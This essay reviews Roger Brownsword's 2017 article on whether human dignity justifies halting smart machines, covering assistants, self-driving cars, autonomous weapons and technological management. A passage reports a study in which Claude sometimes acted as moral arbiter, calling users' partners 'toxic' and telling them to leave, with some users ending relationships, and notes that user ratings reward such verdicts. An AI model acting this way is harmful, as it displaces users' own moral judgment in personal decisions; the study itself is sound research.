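# Roger Brownsword's "From Erewhon to AlphaGo": does human dignity justify destroying the machines?

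## The question, and what human dignity means in it

Lawyers and ethicists often propose limits to technology on the grounds of human dignity. In *From Erewhon to AlphaGo* (2017), the legal scholar Roger Brownsword asked whether dignity is also a reason to stop developing machines that learn, or to destroy existing ones. Brownsword holds posts at King's College London and Bournemouth University. The article appeared in *Law, Innovation and Technology* 9(1), pages 117 to 153. He first gave it as a keynote in Utrecht in October 2016, seven months after AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol.

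The other half of the title comes from Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). A traveller reaches a remote country whose people punish the sick, sympathise with criminals and forbid machinery. In Sci Phi Journal's retelling, he may be tried for reintroducing machines because of his watch, and he learns the reason for the ban from an old text, "The Book of the Machines". The Erewhonians had destroyed every invention of the previous 271 years because they feared what machines might become.

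Dignity played no part in the Erewhonians' thinking. Brownsword asks whether any account of dignity makes it rational to suspend work on smart machines, his name for machines that use machine learning and can often outperform people at a task. He answers that the machines should stay, but he thinks precaution is due wherever they threaten a short list of things that every human community needs. Precaution means acting against a possible serious harm before anyone is certain of it. He wants international agencies to watch for such threats, and national commissions to help each community settle its social licence, the terms on which it agrees, after public debate, to accept a technology.

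Brownsword grants that some people might call losing a game to a machine an indignity, but he thinks it raises no serious question about human dignity. This follows from his definitions, because Lee Sedol was as able to choose his own aims and tell right from wrong after losing to AlphaGo as he was before. Brownsword is more worried about digital assistants, self-driving vehicles, autonomous weapons and the use of machines in criminal justice.

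### What every community needs

Brownsword starts with three things that regulators must protect regardless of what their community values. He calls them the commons' conditions.

To exist at all, people need air, food, water, shelter, medical treatment, protection from assault, and an ecosystem that can support human life. To be agents, they must be able to choose their own ends, work out how to reach them, make and follow rules, and form a sense of who they are. That requires enough trust in other people, and enough predictability, to plan for something beyond self-defence. A moral community, whose members try to do the right thing for the right reason, needs people who have had the chance to develop moral judgment and still have occasions to use it.

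He separates the three with imaginary cases. In one, smart machines enslave humanity and keep a few well-maintained specimens in a zoo, where they have what they need to exist but no agency. Orwell's *1984* and Huxley's *Brave New World* are dystopias of the same kind, since their citizens survive but do not run their own lives. In Anthony Burgess's *A Clockwork Orange* (1962), the state conditions a violent young man until violence makes him ill. In B. F. Skinner's *Walden Two* (1948), a planned community trains its children to behave well. People in both books do the right thing but seem to have no choice about it. Brownsword calls Burgess's world dystopian and finds Skinner's supposed utopia at least worrying.

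Brownsword admits in a footnote that it can be unclear whether an act bears on existence or on agency. He thinks this matters little, because regulators only have to know whether something threatens any of the conditions.

Brownsword treats these conditions as things people need whatever their projects or moral beliefs, so a regulator who protects them takes nobody's side. He concludes that if someone in a democratic debate proposes licensing smart machines in a way that might compromise one of the conditions, regulators should treat the proposal as unreasonable. The social licence covers only the proposals that remain. He keeps to this scheme in a later chapter, in *AI and Fundamental Rights*, which connects "catastrophic" uses of AI with damage to the conditions for existence and agency.

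### Three senses of dignity

Brownsword uses dignity at two levels. He calls the lower one HD1, but foundational dignity is a plainer name. At this level, people show their dignity when they freely choose to do what they judge right, and regulators respect it by maintaining the conditions for such choices. Foundational dignity does not specify what is right, but it rules out a treatment like the one in Burgess's novel, even if the treatment led only to good acts.

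Brownsword uses "human dignity" in three senses. Sometimes he means the capacity to see the importance of doing right and to act on it, sometimes the virtue of freely trying to do the right thing for the right reason, and sometimes the conditions that make both possible. His advice to regulators rests on the third sense, while most of the objections are to the first.

At the upper level, dignity is itself an answer to the question of what is right, and it has two versions. Rights-based dignity (HD2a) is the ground of individual rights, such as due process and equal treatment. Duty-based dignity (HD2b) is the source of duties that people owe to others, to their community and to themselves. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Dignity* draws much the same distinction, between justice-based rights and virtue-based obligations. The two versions conflict on assisted dying, where supporters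 of HD2a defend a person's right to "death with dignity" and supporters of HD2b oppose it.

Duties to oneself are the most distinctive part of HD2b. In *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, for example, van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025) argue that chatbots imitate human talk but lack the moral and rational capacities that real mutual respect requires, and that a person who treats one as a moral agent can fail in self-respect. Their account of dignity is relational and differs from Brownsword's, but the example shows what HD2b adds, because such a user infringes nobody's rights and HD2a therefore gives no ground for complaint.

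Anyone who holds a rights-based or a duty-based view must want there to be people who can hold it and act on it. Damage to any of the commons' conditions therefore violates both HD2a and HD2b, and damage to the conditions for moral choice also violates HD1. But officials who let a machine deny someone a hearing may breach HD2a without violating HD1, because everybody's capacity for moral choice stays intact. Brownsword therefore asks of each use of machine learning whether it compromises the conditions for moral community and whether it is compatible with dignity as a standard of right action. He expects people with moral aspirations to agree that the conditions must not be compromised, and to go on disagreeing about what else dignity requires.

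### Does the argument hold?

Set out in steps, the case for giving foundational dignity this special standing runs as follows.

1. Moral views disagree about what is right.
2. All of them need people who can judge what is right and choose to do it.
3. So the conditions for judging and choosing belong to no particular moral view, and everyone who holds one has reason to protect them.
4. So no community may license a machine that destroys those conditions.

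Hardly anyone will contest step 1. Step 2 is weaker, and Brownsword partly concedes this. He calls HD1 foundational to any moral position, yet late in the article he allows that utilitarians, who judge acts by the welfare they produce, might reject dignity except where humiliation or degrading conditions cause distress. They would have good reason to. If conditioning criminals makes everyone better off, including the criminals, a utilitarian has no further complaint. She needs only somebody who can work out what promotes welfare, and it is not obvious that this somebody has to be human. She may still want to protect moral choice, since people who judge for themselves catch mistakes that obedient people would carry out. But that reason holds only as long as protecting moral choice promotes welfare, so it does not make moral choice non-negotiable.

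So HD1 is neutral only among views that value doing the right thing for the right reason. These include the rights-based and duty-based views that Brownsword mostly has in mind, whose supporters disagree about many other things. His claim that all agents "who have moral aspirations" will accept HD1 is true if having moral aspirations already means caring about reasons as well as results. The argument is then conditional on a community wanting to be a moral community in his sense, in which case it cannot permit the loss of the means of being one. Brownsword claims more than this in places, but the conditional version is still worth having because most communities that hold people responsible for what they do would say they want to be such a community.

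Brownsword could have claimed more by using an argument that Alan Gewirth made in *Reason and Morality* (1978) and Deryck Beyleveld defended in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). Gewirth argued that agency alone commits a person to rights. Anyone who acts for a purpose must value freedom and well-being, since nobody can pursue purposes without them. She must therefore claim a right to them. Her only ground for the claim is that she is an agent, so consistency obliges her to grant the same right to every other agent. If the argument works, even a regulator with no moral aspirations has to respect the commons' conditions, and the utilitarian is mistaken.

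Brownsword mentions the argument in a footnote but sets it aside, saying that not much depends on it so long as regulators are dealing with people who have moral aspirations. That seems right for the conditional version. Setting the argument aside is probably also prudent, because Gewirth's rights are HD2a rights. If Brownsword had built on them, he would have decided the debate against defenders of HD2b from the start, and could no longer have offered the commons' conditions as neutral ground. Setting it aside does, however, leave him with little to say to someone who asks why she should care about other people's agency as well as her own. He writes that agents who "reason impartially" will see that everyone has a stake in the commons, but he assumes the impartiality that Gewirth tried to prove an agent must have.

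Christian Illies, who read a draft, asked Brownsword from whose viewpoint people decide what humans have in common. Brownsword takes the viewpoint of regulators whose job is to sustain communities of agents with moral aspirations. He knows that some people deny that the conditions deserve protection, and his extreme example is the view that humanity has a moral duty to end its own existence. He replies that either regulators need not take such a view seriously, or its supporters can present it to regulators only if the conditions are already in place.

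A person arguing for human extinction must be alive and free to argue, but she need not want those conditions to last. She can rely on them now to argue for ending them later. Her position is really excluded by how the regulator's role is defined. Illies suggested adding the long-term sustainability of the moral community as a further condition, and Brownsword accepted that this might strengthen the argument. The addition would cover the future, but only by including the disputed conclusion in the list of conditions.

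The definition of HD1 also seems to leave out infants, people with late dementia and people with profound intellectual disabilities. They cannot judge what is right and act on that judgment, so if the distinctive value of humans lies in that capacity, it is unclear where theirs lies. *Human dignity and the metaphysical crisis in postmodern ethics*, a paper from an international federation of Catholic medical associations, raises this objection against modern accounts of dignity in general, arguing that criteria such as autonomy or cognitive performance exclude the most vulnerable.

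Brownsword has a partial answer. The conditions for existence protect every human being, with or without moral judgment, and the moral conditions include those for development, which covers children. Regulators would in any case use HD1 to decide what to preserve, not who counts. But HD1 cannot explain what is wrong with humiliating a man with advanced dementia who has food, safety and no remaining power of moral choice. To explain that, Brownsword has to move up a level to HD2a or HD2b, where people no longer agree. In *Human dignity and AI*, an article in the same journal, Teo (2023) gives four readings of dignity: nobody should treat a person as a mere instrument; people have an inherent self-worth, which they exercise partly through autonomy; humanity as a whole deserves protection; and so do vulnerable classes of persons. The commons' conditions include clear counterparts to autonomy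 and the protection of humanity, but not to special protection for the vulnerable.

Step 4 is sound for a machine that would destroy the conditions for moral choice. In practice, Brownsword worries mostly about a slower change, in which people who could judge for themselves gradually stop doing so. Everyone with a moral view may have reason to resist the loss of moral choice without having reason to resist each small reduction in it. Brownsword sees this difficulty and leaves each community to assess what conditions it requires and how cautious to be when it is unsure. This reopens to local debate a fair part of what the hard rule had settled.

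### Is the word too vague for law?

Rueda, Ausín and colleagues (2025) complain in *Why dignity is a troubling concept for AI ethics* that "dignity" can mean almost anything, which makes even a sound argument based on it of little use to legislators. They point out that ethicists have invoked dignity both for and against care robots for old people, and that campaigners use it as a slogan. Often it stands in for something more definite, such as autonomy, equality or protection from harm, and they would rather argue about that directly. They also argue that if dignity is an inviolable worth that every human being has, no machine can take it away, and the most anyone can do is act as if it were not there.

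The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, is their leading example. It uses "dignity" six times, as a value and as a right, without defining it. The Act's recitals are opening paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. *Recital 28* (2024) condemns manipulative, exploitative and social control practices as contrary to the Union's value of respect for human dignity. *Recital 31* warns that social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character, may violate a "right to dignity". In *Human dignity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Teo (2025) finds the role of dignity in the Act unclear and inconsistent.

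The European Union's legislators referred to human dignity again in an amendment of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). It prohibits AI systems that providers intend for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent, and systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. The prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026 (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). The legislators' reasons for them include the victims' human dignity, listed with autonomy, integrity and private life.

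However, a rule can be clear even if the reason for it is undefined. Whether the ban on intimate images applies depends on whether the image is realistic, what it shows, whether viewers can identify the person and whether that person consented. A court can decide these questions without defining dignity. Rueda and colleagues could fairly reply that the legislators might then have left the word out.

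Lamberton, Ruster and colleagues (2025) give them the best reply in *Dignity, properly used, could be a useful construct in AI ethics*. They agree that much talk of dignity is sloppy, and ask people to specify which sense of the word they mean. But they deny that autonomy or equality can replace dignity. They think dignity relates to its components in the same way as socioeconomic status, which depends on income, education and occupation but cannot be replaced by income alone.

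Brownsword had met their demand for precision eight years earlier, though neither side of the exchange cites him. His senses of dignity can be used to classify the EU's language rather well. The objection to manipulation and social control is close to HD1 and the conditions for agency. The right that social scoring may violate is HD2a. The ban on intimate images also fits HD2a, because the person's consent lifts it; a supporter of HD2b might want to forbid some of those images even with consent. If the legislators had marked this difference, judges would have some guide to when consent settles a question of dignity.

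The remaining charge is that dignity merely stands in for something else. This is true of HD1 but does it little harm. Steps 1 to 4 above make the complete argument without using the word "dignity", which adds emphasis and a link to human rights law, but no premise. HD1 also avoids the puzzle about inviolable worth, because it concerns conditions, which people can destroy even if they cannot destroy worth. HD2a and HD2b are harder to rephrase, since their supporters disagree about what dignity demands, and legislators who put the word into a statute without defining it leave that disagreement to the courts.

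## Leaving moral choices to machines: assistants, vehicles and weapons

A person delegates a moral choice when she lets a machine decide what she ought to do. A community can do the same on its roads or in its wars. Foundational dignity lies in freely choosing what one judges to be right, so it matters who judges, even when the machine's answer is good. Brownsword examines delegation to assistants, vehicles and weapons. His clearest worry about foundational dignity concerns assistants, even though they look the most harmless.

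### Diana and her assistant

Brownsword borrows an example from Mireille Hildebrandt's *Smart Technologies and the End(s) of Law* (2015). Diana is a sales representative for a large hotel group. A digital assistant organises her life through her phone, house, car and office systems, and exchanges information with traffic control, health services, businesses and government agencies.

Most of what such an assistant does leaves moral choices to the user. Brownsword thinks that a system that keeps recommending more of what Diana already likes may make it harder for her to become a different sort of person. He treats this mainly as a matter of balancing the interests of people who want more of the same against those of people who want to experiment. Diana's consent may also be too weak to justify what companies do with her personal data, which would trouble supporters of a rights-based view of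 dignity. Brownsword becomes more worried if Diana starts asking her assistant to analyse her moral dilemmas and tell her how to act.

Brownsword has no objection if Diana uses the assistant as a "critical friend" that challenges her thinking but leaves the decision to her. He objects if she habitually relies on its moral expertise or knowingly hands the decision over. Her action may be the same either way. Suppose she has heard that a colleague is about to lose his job and wonders whether to warn him. If the assistant mentions a consideration she had missed, and she weighs it and warns him, she has done what she judges right. If she warns him because she always does what the assistant says, she has made no moral judgment.

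One such episode does little harm. Brownsword fears that people will find the advice so compelling that they follow it routinely, and that a society may be unable to reverse the habit. He knows that this is a slippery-slope argument and that such arguments deserve suspicion, so he claims only that if people are moving towards this habit and won't be able to reverse it, everyone with moral aspirations has an interest in precaution.

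As a precaution, Brownsword suggests limiting what assistants can do. He accepts an assistant that prompts its user to ask moral questions, but thinks one that also gives moral advice may have "one functionality too many". This is stricter than the line he drew for Diana. A critical friend who may only ask questions can offer little criticism, and Diana would still be free to disagree with advice. The rule would also be hard to write, because a question can serve as advice, as in "Have you thought about how he will feel if he hears it from someone else?"

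Brownsword also notes the opposite difficulty, which Jason Millar and Ian Kerr raise in a 2016 chapter on expert robots, that it might become morally problematic for people *not* to defer to the expertise of smart machines. If a doctor overrules a system with a much better diagnostic record and the patient dies, "I wanted to decide for myself" is a poor defence. If the same held for moral advice, Diana would sometimes have to set her own judgment aside to do the right thing.

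But moral expertise probably doesn't work like medical expertise. Doctors can usually find out whether a diagnosis was right, so a machine can build up a record. Moral verdicts are much harder to score, because people who disagree about a verdict will tend to disagree about its score. Diana would be foolish to ignore a better-informed source on how likely her colleague is to lose his job, but no source has a comparable record on what she owes him.

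### What people ask chatbots

Today's chatbots give the kind of advice that Brownsword thought machines perhaps should not give. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, in which 68% said they had asked AI for advice. That figure covers advice of every kind, so the share who ask moral questions could be much smaller.

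Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, come closer to Diana's case. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on several scales, including how far users handed their moral judgments to the chatbot. At "none", the chatbot helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. At "moderate", it has become the arbiter of right and wrong, and users ask it whether they are good people. At "severe", users systematically outsource moral judgment. The scale runs roughly from Brownsword's critical friend to the habitual reliance he fears.

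Severe cases were rare, occurring in 1 in 2,100 conversations according to The Decoder, a technology news site. At that rate, the researchers' hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 48,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, compared with less than 1% of conversations about software development.

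The researchers looked more closely at 7,883 conversations in which users delegated moral judgment to a moderate or severe degree. Nearly all the users had asked for a verdict, with questions such as "am I wrong", and few disputed it. In one group of severe cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them, and some users ended relationships on that basis.

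These ratings are fairly rough. Over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and a model that rated every moderate case as mild would also meet that standard. The two lead authors also wrote the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude, though the results are not very favorable to Claude.

The study partly supports Brownsword by showing that some people ask a machine for moral verdicts and accept them without much argument. It does not show that they become worse at judging for themselves, because the researchers could not follow anyone beyond a single conversation. The researchers also found no case in which a user had actually adopted a value judgment at odds with her own values. They warn against taking comfort from this, because their method could detect such a case only if the user recognised the harm and said so in the same conversation.

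Sharma and colleagues also use a different standard from Brownsword's, asking whether a person's judgments and actions are true to her own values. Suppose Diana relies on a chatbot that knows her values perfectly and always gives the verdict she would have reached with more time. By their standard she has lost nothing, but Brownsword would still object, because she has stopped judging for herself. Anyone who thinks Diana is fine probably cares about whether people live by their values and can accept a great deal of delegation, while anyone who thinks something has gone wrong shares the intuition behind foundational dignity.

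The study suggests a better remedy than a ban on advice. Regulators could ask for assistants that behave as they do at the "none" end of the scale, where the user hears several views and decides for herself. This would preserve the assistant's role as a critical friend, and regulators could check for it because the researchers have already built a rough test. They could not leave it to the market. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that the researchers had flagged, so a company that trains its chatbot on user ratings has some incentive to supply verdicts.

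### Trolleys, tunnels and the override

Self-driving cars raise the same question but leave less time to answer it. In Brownsword's version of the trolley problem, the choice is between killing or injuring one innocent person and killing or injuring several. In the tunnel problem, the car must kill either its passenger or a child outside.

Brownsword does not think the trolley problem is a serious obstacle. In his view, a moralist can plausibly say either that killing one person is the lesser evil, or that one innocent life weighs as much as many, so neither option is better. A car that minimises deaths is right on the first view and no worse than any other car on the second. Only someone who wanted the car to kill more people would object. He adds that a human driver would do no better, since she would have almost no time to think and would act on instinct.

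This is too quick, because many people think it matters how the deaths come about. If the car is heading towards five people and could swerve into a bystander on the pavement, they may hold that swerving wrongs the bystander in a way that failing to save the five does not. They believe a person's right not to be killed does not give way just because others would benefit, even though they don't want more people to die. This is a familiar rights-based position, so some of Brownsword's own supporters of HD2a are likely to hold it. He avoids the difficulty only by not saying whether the car has to turn.

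Brownsword is more cautious about the tunnel case, where one person dies either way, so minimising deaths doesn't determine what the car should do. The car might sacrifice its passengers on the grounds that cars of this kind introduce the new risk, but he accepts that moralists can reasonably disagree. He also notes that some people might refuse to travel on those terms even if they thought them right.

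Brownsword's main argument is that human judgment can still govern a car that has no driver. If a community has debated how its cars should behave and written the answer into the social licence, people exercised their moral judgment before the car left the factory. This seems right, though limited. We do not usually think that a town gives up its moral responsibility by deciding in advance which roads an ambulance may close.

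Brownsword then considers whether passengers should also have any of three kinds of control. The most modest is an emergency override, which would let them stop to help a stranger or rush someone to hospital. The case for this is strong, because a car that could not stop would prevent its passengers from doing the right thing.

He also suggests that where a community is divided, as over the tunnel, each user should have to confirm the default setting or enter her own view. This at least lets her consider the question when she has time to think. But many people would probably press "confirm" with little thought, as they do with a website's terms and conditions. The setting would also determine whether a child who had no say in it lives or dies.

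The boldest proposal is that passengers should be able to override even a default that everyone thinks right, so that they keep the opportunity to do wrong. Brownsword calls this "a hostage to fortune" but thinks that a moral community might take it seriously. His own argument about drivers counts against it. If people in a trolley case have no time for moral judgment, an override would mostly let them act on instinct, and whoever was in front of the car would bear the consequences. Foundational dignity requires that people have enough occasions for moral choice, and a community can provide those without making every collision one of them.

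Millar and Kerr's argument is also strongest here, because investigators can count crashes but not moral errors. If the car has the better safety record, a passenger who takes over because she prefers to be in charge has little justification to offer anyone she hits.

### Weapons and the meaning of a death

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without meaningful human control. In a 2016 chapter that Brownsword quotes, Peter Asaro argues that they offend against the dignity of the people they kill. He thinks a combatant can die with dignity only if the death has some meaning, which requires that someone intended it for a reason. A death that nobody decided on is arbitrary in his view.

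Brownsword doubts that a drone strike is less dignified than "being slaughtered by machine gun fire". He thinks any war attacks the commons' conditions so thoroughly that it will usually violate HD1, with or without autonomous weapons. As with cars, he argues that nobody abdicates responsibility by leaving the decision to a machine, provided it kills in line with the considered moral judgment of its designers and of the communities that endorse its use.

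Brownsword leaves room for other objections. A military code of honour might come to forbid such weapons as contrary to dignity, and using them would then breach HD2a or HD2b. The weapons might also lower respect for human life indirectly, especially if police forces began using them on civilians.

The machine-gun comparison does weaken Asaro's argument. A shell that kills whoever happens to be in a trench involves no decision about any particular soldier, and if that makes a death undignified, then much of modern warfare was undignified long before autonomous weapons existed. Asaro could reply that somebody decided to fire at that trench at that moment. But somebody also decides to launch an autonomous weapon, so the difference is one of degree and depends on how much is left to the weapon after launch.

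However, Asaro is concerned with the dignity of the person who dies, whereas Brownsword's main reply is about the moral agency of the people who kill. Protecting one may not protect the other, because the people at risk do not always take part in the social licence. A pedestrian can usually vote, protest or give evidence in the debate about the cars in her town, but a soldier or villager on the other side of a war has no part in the debate about the weapon that kills him. The enemy community's considered judgment may show that its own moral faculties are intact, but it gives the victim no reason to accept his treatment. Brownsword does not discuss this difference, which undermines the analogy between cars and weapons.

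Ulgen's later Kantian account, in *AI and the Crisis of the Self*, connects the two sides. She argues that dignity has two dimensions. People have a status as agents who can reason, judge and choose, and they are owed treatment that does not diminish those capacities. She thinks people are too willing to give up decisions to machines, including the selection of human targets. She objected to the algorithms that graded students during the Covid-19 pandemic because they reduced individuals to statistics without applying human judgment. A similar objection applies more strongly to a weapon that kills people because they match a profile, whatever the community that approved the profile intended.

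But Ulgen also cites reports that remote drone pilots, who watch their targets on video from thousands of miles away, can become morally disengaged and less inhibited about killing, and that their mistakes have killed civilians. Those pilots are humans "in the loop", meaning they take part in the decision to kill when it is made. If Ulgen is right about them, a human decision does not guarantee the respect that Asaro wants from it. This supports Brownsword's view that asking whether a human is in the loop is the wrong way to frame the issue.

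### When the machine surprises its designers

Brownsword's answer for both cars and weapons relies on people approving the machine's conduct in advance. But he reports that AlphaGo's developers were surprised by how effective their learning algorithms were. It is unclear whether people have approved a machine's behaviour if the machine learned it and nobody foresaw it.

AlphaGo is a fairly unproblematic example because the surprise was in how well it played. Its designers chose its aim, winning at Go, and the rules limited its moves. A community could likewise approve a car's aims and limits without foreseeing every manoeuvre. Approval is harder when what the machine learns is itself morally important. Suppose a car has learned to recognise pedestrians but often fails to recognise those pushing bicycles. It could perfectly follow an approved rule of minimising deaths, by its own count, and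 still kill someone the community meant it to spare, because the community never approved the way it counts people.

Brownsword has a reasonable answer for cars. A community can make testing and reporting part of the licence, and correct or withdraw a car that behaves unexpectedly. Cars drive many miles in fairly similar conditions, and people usually notice a fatal crash in a city, so mistakes should be discovered. Approval would then be a continuing process, which fits his idea of a licence that people can renegotiate.

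It is much harder to see this working for weapons. Enemies change their behaviour to deceive them, so peacetime tests are a poor guide. If a weapon has learned to mistake farmers for fighters, the people best placed to report the error may be dead, and the army that used the weapon has little incentive to investigate. Nobody can foresee soldiers' actions either, but a soldier can look at the man in front of him and refuse to fire, and a court can try him if he should have refused. An autonomous weapon relies entirely on judgments people made in advance. When those judgments don't cover the case, Asaro's complaint becomes stronger, because nobody has decided on this death, even at the design stage.

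Brownsword's defence of weapons also assumes that communities have reached a considered judgment about them, which they have not done internationally. In November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a five-day review conference. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or whether it will be legally binding. The consensus requirement allows a single government to block the text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) likewise describes the result as more talks with no firm commitment.

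According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, whose director Løvold quotes, armies are already deploying autonomous weapons technology on the battlefield. A government may have its own public's approval for these weapons, but only the international debate could include the people they are used against, and that debate has not yet produced any terms.

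## Making wrongdoing impossible: technological management and criminal justice

Brownsword uses the term "technological management" for designing products, places or processes so that nobody can do the unwanted act, or so that no person is involved who might do it or suffer from it. For example, a driver can choose whether to obey a speed-limit sign, but she has no such choice if her car cannot exceed the limit. Technological management goes further than the reliance on assistants that worried him in Diana's case, because Diana can always ignore her assistant.

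In *Law School 2061*, a review of two of Brownsword's later books, the legal theorist William Lucy explains why technological management appeals to regulators. Rules are lax, because people can break them and risk the penalty, and indirect, because they work only by influencing what people decide to do. A speed limiter has neither weakness. But in *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?*, Ződi and Bódig (2025) hold that guidance is normative only while people can still fail to comply, so on their view a speed limiter may no longer guide anyone.

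### Twenty years of one idea

Brownsword had been developing this idea for over a decade before writing about AlphaGo. In "Code, Control, and Choice" (2005) he contrasted an "East coast" style of regulation, which relies on rules, with a "West coast" style, which relies on code and design. His *In the year 2061* (2015) predicted that technological management would by then stand alongside legal, moral and social norms. He went further in a lecture on the same theme, where he expected the domain of law to have shrunk as rules gave way, according to the University of Bristol's notice for it, *In the Year 2061*.

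In *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), Brownsword asked what we should make of it if design takes over from rules in controlling crime and protecting health. In an article published the same year, *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, he placed the tools on a spectrum. Cameras are at the soft end because they make rule-breaking riskier but still possible, while technological management is at the hard end. His later *Law 3.0* describes three ways of thinking about a problem, which are applying general rules (Law 1.0), asking whether the rules serve their purpose (Law 2.0), and also considering whether a technical fix could support or replace them (Law 3.0). When reports of drones closed Gatwick Airport in 2018, some people wanted stricter rules and others wanted drones that could not fly near an airport.

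His recent work is less definite about where technological management should stop. Brownsword (2025), in *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, expects communities to draw red lines around it and to keep renegotiating them. He also lists the foundational conditions that good governance must maintain: respect for planetary boundaries, peaceful co-existence and a context that supports agency. He doesn't list the conditions for moral development separately, as he did in 2017. He may think that agency covers them. If he doesn't, he no longer gives special protection to the conditions on which his deepest objection to technological management rests.

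### Even perfect prevention

In the 2017 article, Brownsword raises that objection against a technology that prevents every crime and never stops anyone from doing anything innocent. There would be no victims, and nobody would be treated unjustly. But people would be doing the only thing they could do, and someone else would have decided that it was right. On this argument, the technology compromises foundational dignity (HD1), however accurate it is.

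Brownsword then doubts his own objection, because people have used locks and safes for centuries without fatally damaging the conditions for moral community, and even a much more managed society might leave enough occasions for moral choice. He replies that he is discussing concerted action by the state, whereas locks are isolated private measures. He adds that a difference of degree can still matter, as it does between warm and hot. He leaves each community to find its own threshold.

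Communities sometimes reject technological management. Brownsword recalls a proposal in the United States for cars that would not start unless the occupants wore seat belts. The Department of Transportation estimated that this would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Congress turned against the proposal in 1974, largely because members regarded the car as a private space. Their objection was about liberty, though, and doesn't show where moral choice begins to suffer.

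The example of locks suggests that people can keep the right motive even when they have no option of doing wrong. An honest neighbour leaves a house alone because it isn't hers, whether or not the owner has locked it. A driver who keeps to 30 because children are playing nearby acts on her own judgment even if her car couldn't go any faster. Brownsword describes doing right when one could do wrong as the "paradigmatic" expression of dignity, so cases like these could also express it.

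It is harder to say how the driver would have come to care about the children if nobody had ever let her drive too fast. Lucy argues that agency is like playing the piano, because people need practice to get better at it and can also get worse. Frequent and automatic use of technological management leaves less room for that practice. *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency* (Lucy, 2024) argues that agency can be quantified and that a move from law to technological management would reduce the amount of it in the world. A reduction may still leave people with enough agency, and the piano comparison is no evidence that people in managed environments judge worse elsewhere. But the comparison suggests that asking how much moral practice a device takes away is a better test than counting devices. A phone that blocked children's lies would probably take away more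 practice than an airport that stopped every bomber, since few people need practice at not blowing up aircraft, although the phone would prevent far less harm.

Civil disobedience raises a different problem, because when a law is unjust, the act that technology prevents may be the right one. The motives of honest people offer no reassurance in that case. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her bus seat because it was physically possible to break the rule. Brownsword lists disobedience among the occasions for moral choice that might survive technological management, but it seems among the most vulnerable, because a regulator who wants full compliance has strong reason to make it impossible.

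Lucy ends his review with an imagined history, written in 2061. Some countries have followed Brownsword's advice and mix rules with technology. Others manage nearly everything by technology and have little need for lawyers. A third group, which some people call "Erewhon jurisdictions", has given up technological management, simplified its laws and seemingly flourished. These countries have kept their machines, including autonomous vehicles. Their courts develop a no-fault liability rule for the vehicles from the law on animals, and the mixed jurisdictions later copy it. The story is speculative, but it separates keeping machines from governing by them, which Butler's Erewhonians did not do.

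### A question left for another day

Whether perfect prevention offends HD1 depends on a disagreement that Brownsword describes and then sets aside. Unrestricted moralists think people should aim to do the right thing for the right reason in everything, even refraining from murder. Restricted moralists think this aim applies fully only to acts that do not directly affect the commons' conditions. Restricted moralists agree that everyone has a duty to protect those conditions, but they don't necessarily mind if technology protects them.

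In a community whose core criminal law protects the conditions for agency, an unrestricted moralist worries that if the police add cameras and DNA identification, fear of detection will crowd out moral reasons. If technology then makes the crimes impossible, people need neither moral reasons nor fear of detection to comply. She concludes that the community has compromised HD1, though a restricted moralist may see no problem.

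Brownsword asks whether the unrestricted view has any rational basis where rules have failed and technology would work, and whether the restricted view leaves people enough to decide for themselves. He answers neither question, though his verdict on crime prevention depends on the answers. The HD1 objection to perfectly accurate prevention of serious crime holds only if the unrestricted moralists are right. His practical advice, to keep the machines and strongly protect people they wrongly flag, is enough only if the restricted moralists are right, because it does nothing for the moral choices of people the machines flag correctly. He partly admits this by introducing the second line of thought with "even if". But leaving the questions open matters, because on the unrestricted view his own limit on social licences would require regulators to refuse the system, however well it treats the innocent.

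The restricted view seems right about violent crime. If murder is left possible so that people can choose not to commit it, potential victims bear the risk. The view has more trouble with Brownsword's second question, because ordinary lies and broken promises also damage the trust and predictability that agency needs. If every such act counts as an attack on the commons, restricted moralists could let technology take over most of morality. They need to limit their exception to grave damage, but Brownsword does not explain how to measure it.

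### What a risk score judges

In criminal justice, machines also estimate how likely a person is to offend, and officials may use these risk scores to refuse bail or keep a prisoner in custody. Here the main objections come from rights-based dignity (HD2a). Brownsword imagines that John Doe tries to buy a ticket from London to New York and the airline turns him down because a system rates him as too dangerous. It is hard to object if Doe would have tried to bring down the aircraft, but he has a strong complaint if he would not have, or if the rating depends on people who merely resemble him.

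Part of the complaint is that the system judges a person's character instead of anything they have done. Brownsword draws on Nicola Lacey's *In Search of Criminal Responsibility* (2016). Lacey contrasts responsibility based on capacity, which depends on what a person intended or had a fair chance to avoid, with responsibility based on bad character. The two have long competed in English law, and she fears new technologies will strengthen the second. The objection is most serious when officials act against someone who has done nothing. It is weaker for bail, because a judge deciding whether to release a defendant must make some prediction anyway.

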